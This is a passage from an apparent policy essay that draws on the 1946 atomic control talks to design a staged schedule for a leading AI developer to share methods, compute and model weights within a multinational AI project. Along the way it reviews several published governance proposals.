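Comparisons of released models also leave out unreleased ones. 凤凰网 also reported that the charts in Kaplan's article included internal Anthropic models from August, September and November 2026. The November model scored well above the best model Anthropic had released. Other developers may have unreleased models too, so outsiders cannot tell how much such models add to any one company's lead.

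But some followers have caught up faster than you would expect from their hardware. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. Less than six months later, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.5, which scored 148 on Epoch AI's index, against 150 for GPT-5, with overlapping margins of error. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used about one-eleventh of the compute, though it calls its figure for GPT-5's compute speculative. If the estimate is roughly right, Moonshot made up for most of its shortage of compute with better methods, better data or distillation, and a leading state could not count on its chips alone to keep it ahead.

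### A lead of months in a schedule of years

Groves thought the transition to international atomic control would take at least five years, and the UN commission needed six months to produce its first report. If a leading AI developer began similar talks with a four-month lead, others could match its best model before the negotiators agreed on anything.

A lead this short limits how much the leader can lose by disclosure, at least when the rival is close behind. If the leader is four months ahead in methods and its rival has comparable hardware, Ho and colleagues' central estimates imply that releasing all of those methods would bring the rival forward by about two months. The Acheson committee had accepted a possible loss of up to a year. But the AI leader might resist the smaller loss more strongly, because two months would be half of its advantage, while a year was a fifth of the five-year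 programme the committee had in mind.

Anything the leader withheld would also lose value quickly. In 1946 the United States could put bomb design in the last stage and still have something valuable to hand over several years later. If a developer withheld an AI model for two years, anyone could probably download a stronger one by then. If an agreement listed specific models and methods, the leader could comply without disclosing anything that was still valuable. If the agreement covered whatever was newest at each stage, the leader would have to give up its most valuable work as soon as it was finished. Negotiators would have to decide how old a model or method could be when the leader handed it over, a question that hardly arose for a bomb design.

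Slow stages would also help states outside the project. American officials had relied on the uranium monopoly to hold other states back during a long transition. A joint AI project that stopped work for six months to train its members' engineers could fall behind an outside developer.

A lead of a few months could grow, however, if AI systems begin to do most of the research that improves them. The leader's best unreleased model would then speed up work on the next one, while a follower four months behind would be using a weaker model. Kaplan warns against letting this process run without human oversight. With this kind of self-improvement, the leader would also give up much more by disclosing its newest methods and weights, and the other members would have more reason to demand them early.

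## Drafting a disclosure schedule for a multinational AI project

Several researchers have designed joint AI projects in detail, down to voting shares and the location of data centres, but they pay much less attention to how the leading member would hand over what it knows.

### Who would contribute knowledge in the published proposals

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, propose a single, highly secure facility that would be the only place in the world allowed to develop the most advanced AI. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means a system roughly as capable as people at most kinds of work.) Member states would ban training runs above a set size everywhere else. The facility would start with the largest existing models, look for safer designs, and build more capable systems only after proving the earlier ones safe.

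Those existing models belong to companies, and Hausenloy and his co-authors do not explain which company or country would hand them over, when, or in return for what. Their rules concern information leaving the facility. Reviewers would vet research before passing it to other researchers, even in member countries, because a technique for building safer small models might also strengthen large ones. *Taking control* (2023), which proposes policies against extinction risk, including the same consortium, adds an isolated network, security clearances and strict limits on access. Many countries would join the ban on outside development, but few would take part in the advanced research. A typical member would give up its own frontier research in exchange for mainly finished results, such as new medicines.

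Others take CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, as their model. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes "CERN for AI" as a partnership between the United States, its allies and the leading AI companies. In five phases, the partners would agree on a pilot project, train a frontier model, scale up if the pilot succeeds, absorb the remaining private and national projects, and make agreements with adversaries. Allies would contribute money, energy, researchers and their part of the chip supply chain, and the companies would contribute expertise. Moving from one phase to the next depends on investment and success, and the plan sets no date or condition for the companies to disclose their methods.

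The plan is more specific about finished models. Members could use a model through a central service, or the partnership could transfer its weights to licensed bodies in each country and monitor them for copying. Rivals would see redacted results of risk assessments and tests. The paper's main precedent is the F-35 fighter programme, which sorts partner countries into three tiers by how much they pay. A country's tier affects how much technology it receives and how soon it gets the aircraft.

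Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) includes a draft treaty modelled on Intelsat, the international organisation that built a global network of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) had argued that AGI would probably have mainly commercial uses, unlike the work of CERN or the Manhattan Project. Under the draft, the United States and eight other founding members would contribute money, services or products, and hire one or more companies to develop AGI. The project would own whatever the companies produced for it. But those companies would already have most of the valuable knowledge when they signed, and the draft has no rule on when they must share it.

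Forethought proposes deciding by vote whether to release model weights. The United States would have 52 per cent of the shares and the other founders 15 per cent between them. Major decisions, including this one, would need two-thirds of the votes, so the United States could block any release but could not order one alone. The project would also encrypt the weights and divide them among the founders, so that nobody could use them unless two-thirds of the founders agreed.

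The most detailed stages appear in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI. The paper proposes a treaty led by the United States and China that would stop the development of more capable AI, perhaps for decades, and describes a hypothetical six-stage path to it. In the second stage, the two countries would confidentially tell each other every year about their most important AI systems, including each system's purpose and abilities, the hardware it runs on, and the location and capacity of their data centres. They would not share weights or algorithms.

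These stages have no dates, but the same proposal sets exact deadlines for finding chips. On the first day, governments would start monitoring clusters equivalent to more than 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips. They would add those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100, and would have two years to find the rest, down to clusters of just over 16. Deadlines for chips are easy to write because chips are easy to count. A deadline for knowledge needs some other measure, such as the maximum age of a method when its owner hands it over.

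### Zaidi and Dafoe's lessons for staging

Zaidi and Dafoe draw nine lessons from the atomic negotiations. Radical proposals can win serious support, though supporters often have different motives and may have to include people who care mainly about national power. Secrecy and public opinion will shape the debate, and technical experts can have real influence. Governments mostly get by without a clear plan. Agreement is difficult, and attempts at cooperation carry risks.

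The difficulty of reaching agreement affects staging most directly. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that every order of stages favours somebody, and that the parties may also disagree about how large each advantage is. They describe one American idea that might have helped, which was to let the stages overlap. Under a plan written in December 1945 by a State Department committee under Benjamin Cohen and Leo Pasvolsky, work on the next stage could begin before the last was complete, so one unfinished task would not have held up everything else.

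Because of secrecy, the people who set a disclosure schedule may not know what they are trading. In January 1946 American military planners drew up a plan to attack 17 Soviet cities that called for 196 atomic bombs, counting reserves. At the end of that year the United States had about seven. Groves controlled most of the information and used it to win arguments about how long the American lead would last. In an AI project, estimates of what the secrets are worth would come mainly from the companies that hold them, and those companies would have similar reasons to exaggerate.

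Staged releases can also reveal more than their authors intend. The first edition of the Smyth Report mentioned that the Hanford reactors had suffered unexpected "poisoning", in which a by-product of fission absorbs neutrons and slows the reaction. Groves removed the passage from the second edition. Soviet officials compared the two editions, found the deletion and learned what the Americans wanted to hide. If an AI developer released a redacted safety report and later a fuller one, readers could compare them in the same way to learn what the developer had wanted to hide.

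Zaidi and Dafoe's warning about fragile support is a reason to keep a disclosure schedule short. Baruch and his associates backed international control only while it required no large American compromise. If a plan leaves the hardest concession for the fifth year, supporters like these have until then to change their minds.

### An illustrative schedule

The following illustrative schedule uses invented numbers to show how the parts fit together. It assumes that companies in one state, the holder, have methods four months ahead of its closest partner's, and that the partner has similar chips. The months run from the day the treaty takes effect, except in stage 1. "Training computing" means the computing a member uses for training runs above an agreed size.

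| | Stage 1: talks | Stage 2: opening | Stage 3: joint training | Stage 4: full project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information from the holder | Test results, incident reports, an outline of its safety methods | Its safety methods in full, and training methods more than three months old | Training methods more than one month old, data selection, engineers on loan | All methods as they come into use, and its newest model on shared machines |
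| What the others give | Their own results and reports, and a list of their large chip clusters | Access for inspectors to every listed cluster, and a third of their training computing | Their own training methods on the same terms, and two-thirds of their training computing | All of their methods and training computing |
| Trigger | Governments sign a preliminary agreement | The treaty takes effect | Inspectors have checked clusters that hold 90 per cent of listed chips | Outside testers fail to break into the shared machines |
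| Latest date | One month after signature | Month 1 | Month 4 | Month 8 |
| Judge | The secretariat records deliveries | The secretariat records deliveries | A panel of five | The panel, using the testers' report |
| If a member withdraws | It keeps what it has received and gets nothing more | It also takes back its computing, but inspectors stay for a year | Engineers on loan also go home | It also loses access to shared models |

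The holder lists its own clusters in stage 1. It opens them to inspectors and contributes the same share of its training computing on the same days as everyone else.

The age limits are meant to stop the holder from meeting its obligations with obsolete work. On the central estimates of Ho and colleagues, a month's improvement in methods equals a little over two weeks of progress at the frontier. At that rate, a holder whose methods are four months newer than its closest partner's has a lead of about nine weeks. If the schedule released only methods more than six months old, that partner would learn nothing new. The three-month rule in stage 2 gives it one month's worth of methods, which shortens the holder's lead by about two weeks. Stage 3 shortens the lead by about five more weeks and stage 4 by another two, so no single release shortens it by much more than a month. Partners who are further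 behind would gain more at the start.

Computing is also easier to divide than the small American stock of bombs was. Under this schedule, each member gives up its separate training in three equal steps. Companies could keep using their other chips to serve customers.

The treaty would need a rule for a trigger that has not occurred by its latest date. In this version, the stage begins anyway unless four of the five panelists find that one member is responsible for the delay. The project then suspends that member, and the others continue. The holder appoints two panelists, the other members appoint two, and the treaty names the fifth. If the panel wrongly protected a member that was keeping inspectors out, the holder would have to make one more release before it could leave. The deadline does not apply to model weights, because stolen weights cannot be recovered. If the shared machines fail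 the test, the holder's newest model stays on the holder's machines until the shared ones pass, and the other members can query it there.

The panel also needs to know whether the holder has disclosed everything it owes. During stage 3, the joint body could train a model with the disclosed methods and compare it with one the holder trained using a similar amount of computing power. If the joint body's model performed much worse, that would suggest that the holder had withheld a method or had not passed on the skill needed to use it.

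Scher and colleagues require a state that leaves their treaty to give a year's notice and to remove its large chip clusters or make them permanently unusable. A year's notice would work badly in a project that shared new methods every month, because the departing state could spend the year collecting them. In the illustrative schedule, the project and the departing member stop disclosing to each other on the day the member gives notice, and only inspection continues for the year.

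The holder's withdrawal would do the most damage, because it would take home its engineers and most of the chips. To protect the other members, the project could store its jointly trained models in at least two countries and let the remaining members keep running them. Forethought goes further and proposes giving the leaders of every founding member access to kill switches for the project's data centres, half of which would be in the United States. That would discourage the holder from seizing the project, but it would also let a single angry government shut it down.

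### How the schedule handles the problems of 1946

The American plans of 1946 set no dates. This schedule has a date for each stage, but three of the four depend on when the treaty takes effect, and no treaty can force a legislature to vote. Stage 1 might therefore last for years while governments went on collecting one another's test results. The preliminary agreement could expire after twelve months unless enough members had ratified the treaty, so that a stalled ratification would at least hurt everybody.

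The panel decides narrower questions than Baruch's undefined test of whether control is "effective". It can determine by counting, for example, whether inspectors have checked 90 per cent of the listed chips. But a government could meet that threshold while leaving a secret cluster off its list. Members would still have to use their own intelligence services to look for hidden chips, and they would argue about what they found.

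All members accept inspection on the same day, which removes the most obvious inequality of the American plan. But inspection would still reveal more about a country that runs military work in its large data centres than about one that runs only commercial services, just as it would have revealed more about Soviet territory than American territory in 1946. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a trade-off between transparency and security, because inspection thorough enough to reassure one side may expose the other to attack. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* suggests having inspectors check only randomly chosen chips or racks for signs of tampering with remote monitoring. That would protect some secrets, but governments first need monitoring equipment they trust.

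In 1946, while the talks were still going on, Congress reserved a separate decision for itself on sharing industrial information. To avoid this, the holder's legislature could approve the treaty and every scheduled release, with its dates, in a single vote. Zaidi and Dafoe think that the American fight over domestic atomic law hurt the cause of international control, partly because it took up the scientists' time and divided them. A single vote would not stop a later legislature from changing the law, but the treaty could treat such a change as withdrawal, so the other members would immediately know its effect.

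The joint body would receive useful methods in its first month and experienced engineers by its fourth, so it could practise before its first large training run. It would know less about the dangers, because until stage 4 the holder could have a more capable model than anyone else in the project had examined, and the joint body would see only the test results. The treaty should probably let the project's own evaluators test that model on the holder's premises from the first month.

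### Objections to using the atomic case

The 1946 negotiations are a single case, and Zaidi and Dafoe call their failure overdetermined. They think clearer and better-informed policy would probably not have saved the talks, given Stalin's determination to build a bomb, the American military's reliance on its own, and the quarrels over Europe and Iran. We therefore can't conclude that a schedule with dates and a fair judge would have succeeded then, or that it would succeed now. Zaidi and Dafoe instead study how particular decisions worked and give less weight to the outcome. A trigger that lets one dispute stop every later disclosure is a bad design, whatever else went wrong in 1946.

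Britain and Canada's experience is a closer precedent for the allied projects in the recent proposals. Both countries gave the Manhattan Project research and scientists, but after the war the United States shut them out of its decisions and denied them the bomb. A country that joins an American-led AI project today has good reason to ask for disclosure dates before it contributes anything.

Private ownership is a harder problem. The American government owned Hanford and its secrets, but it does not own the methods of Anthropic, Google or OpenAI, so it cannot promise to deliver them. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* estimates that buying the companies would cost trillions of dollars and expects strong legal and political resistance to seizing them. It prefers to make the partnership profitable for the companies, and proposes eventually selling the most advanced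 chips to the partnership first.

Before the treaty took effect, a government could instead sign contracts to buy its companies' existing knowledge on the treaty's schedule. But officials would depend on the companies to list what they knew, and a company might leave out its best methods. Comparing training runs would catch only large omissions. Researchers could also resign rather than teach their competitors. The schedule can work only if the companies are willing, which was much less of a concern for the negotiators of 1946.

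Critics can also point out that AI is harder to verify. Governments can detect an atomic test from far away, and Zaidi and Dafoe think the nuclear supply chain would be easier to control without disrupting industry than AI's. How easily inspectors could find an AI cluster depends on its size. Scher and colleagues expect satellites to be very useful for finding clusters of 10,000 or more H100-equivalents but of little use for clusters of 100, where inspectors would need sales records, informants and black-market monitoring. As AI methods improve, the number of chips needed for a given model also falls, by a factor of three each year on the estimate they use. At that rate, it would fall by about half over the eight months of the schedule.

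Disclosures are easier to check in AI than they were in atomic energy, because a joint AI project can test the methods it receives. The scientists who advised the UN commission in 1946 could not have detected an omission in the American information. A test result might still be hard to interpret, because an inexperienced team could fail even with complete instructions, and a partner that wanted more help could fail on purpose. The holder's engineers would therefore need to watch the test.

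The holder may lose its lead before the schedule reaches its second stage. Its methods in this example are only four months ahead, and governments could easily take longer than that to ratify a treaty. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. The age limits would still cover recent work when the treaty took effect. If the lead disappears during the talks, the holder loses little by disclosing, but its partners also have less reason to make concessions for what it knows, and the project becomes mainly a way of pooling and inspecting chips.

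A growing lead would do more damage to the schedule. If AI systems take over most AI research, a month could bring as much progress as a year does now, and the one-month delay in stage 3 would let the holder pull far ahead. The panel would need the power to shorten that delay quickly. Scher and colleagues plan a conference every three years to review their treaty, which would be much too slow for this.

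Early sharing may also speed up a rival outside the project. A commenter on the online forum copy of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* thought it would be hard, "if not impossible", for a multilateral project to stop its technology from spreading, and that this alone might make such a project undesirable. Fuchs reached Los Alamos through the alliance with Britain, and each additional partner brings in more people who might leak secrets, as he did.

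The schedule limits this damage but does not prevent it. If an outsider had similar chips but methods four months behind the holder's, stealing every method released by stage 3 would advance it by about seven weeks. An outsider further behind would gain more, though a shortage of chips would hold it back. Stealing the weights would do much more damage, so they stay on protected machines and move only after a security test. Keeping the work in one country would not remove the danger, since several Americans also spied on the Manhattan Project. A government that considered even seven weeks too much could stay at stage 2, where the same theft would advance an outsider by only about two, but its partners would then have a weak reason to give up their own projects.
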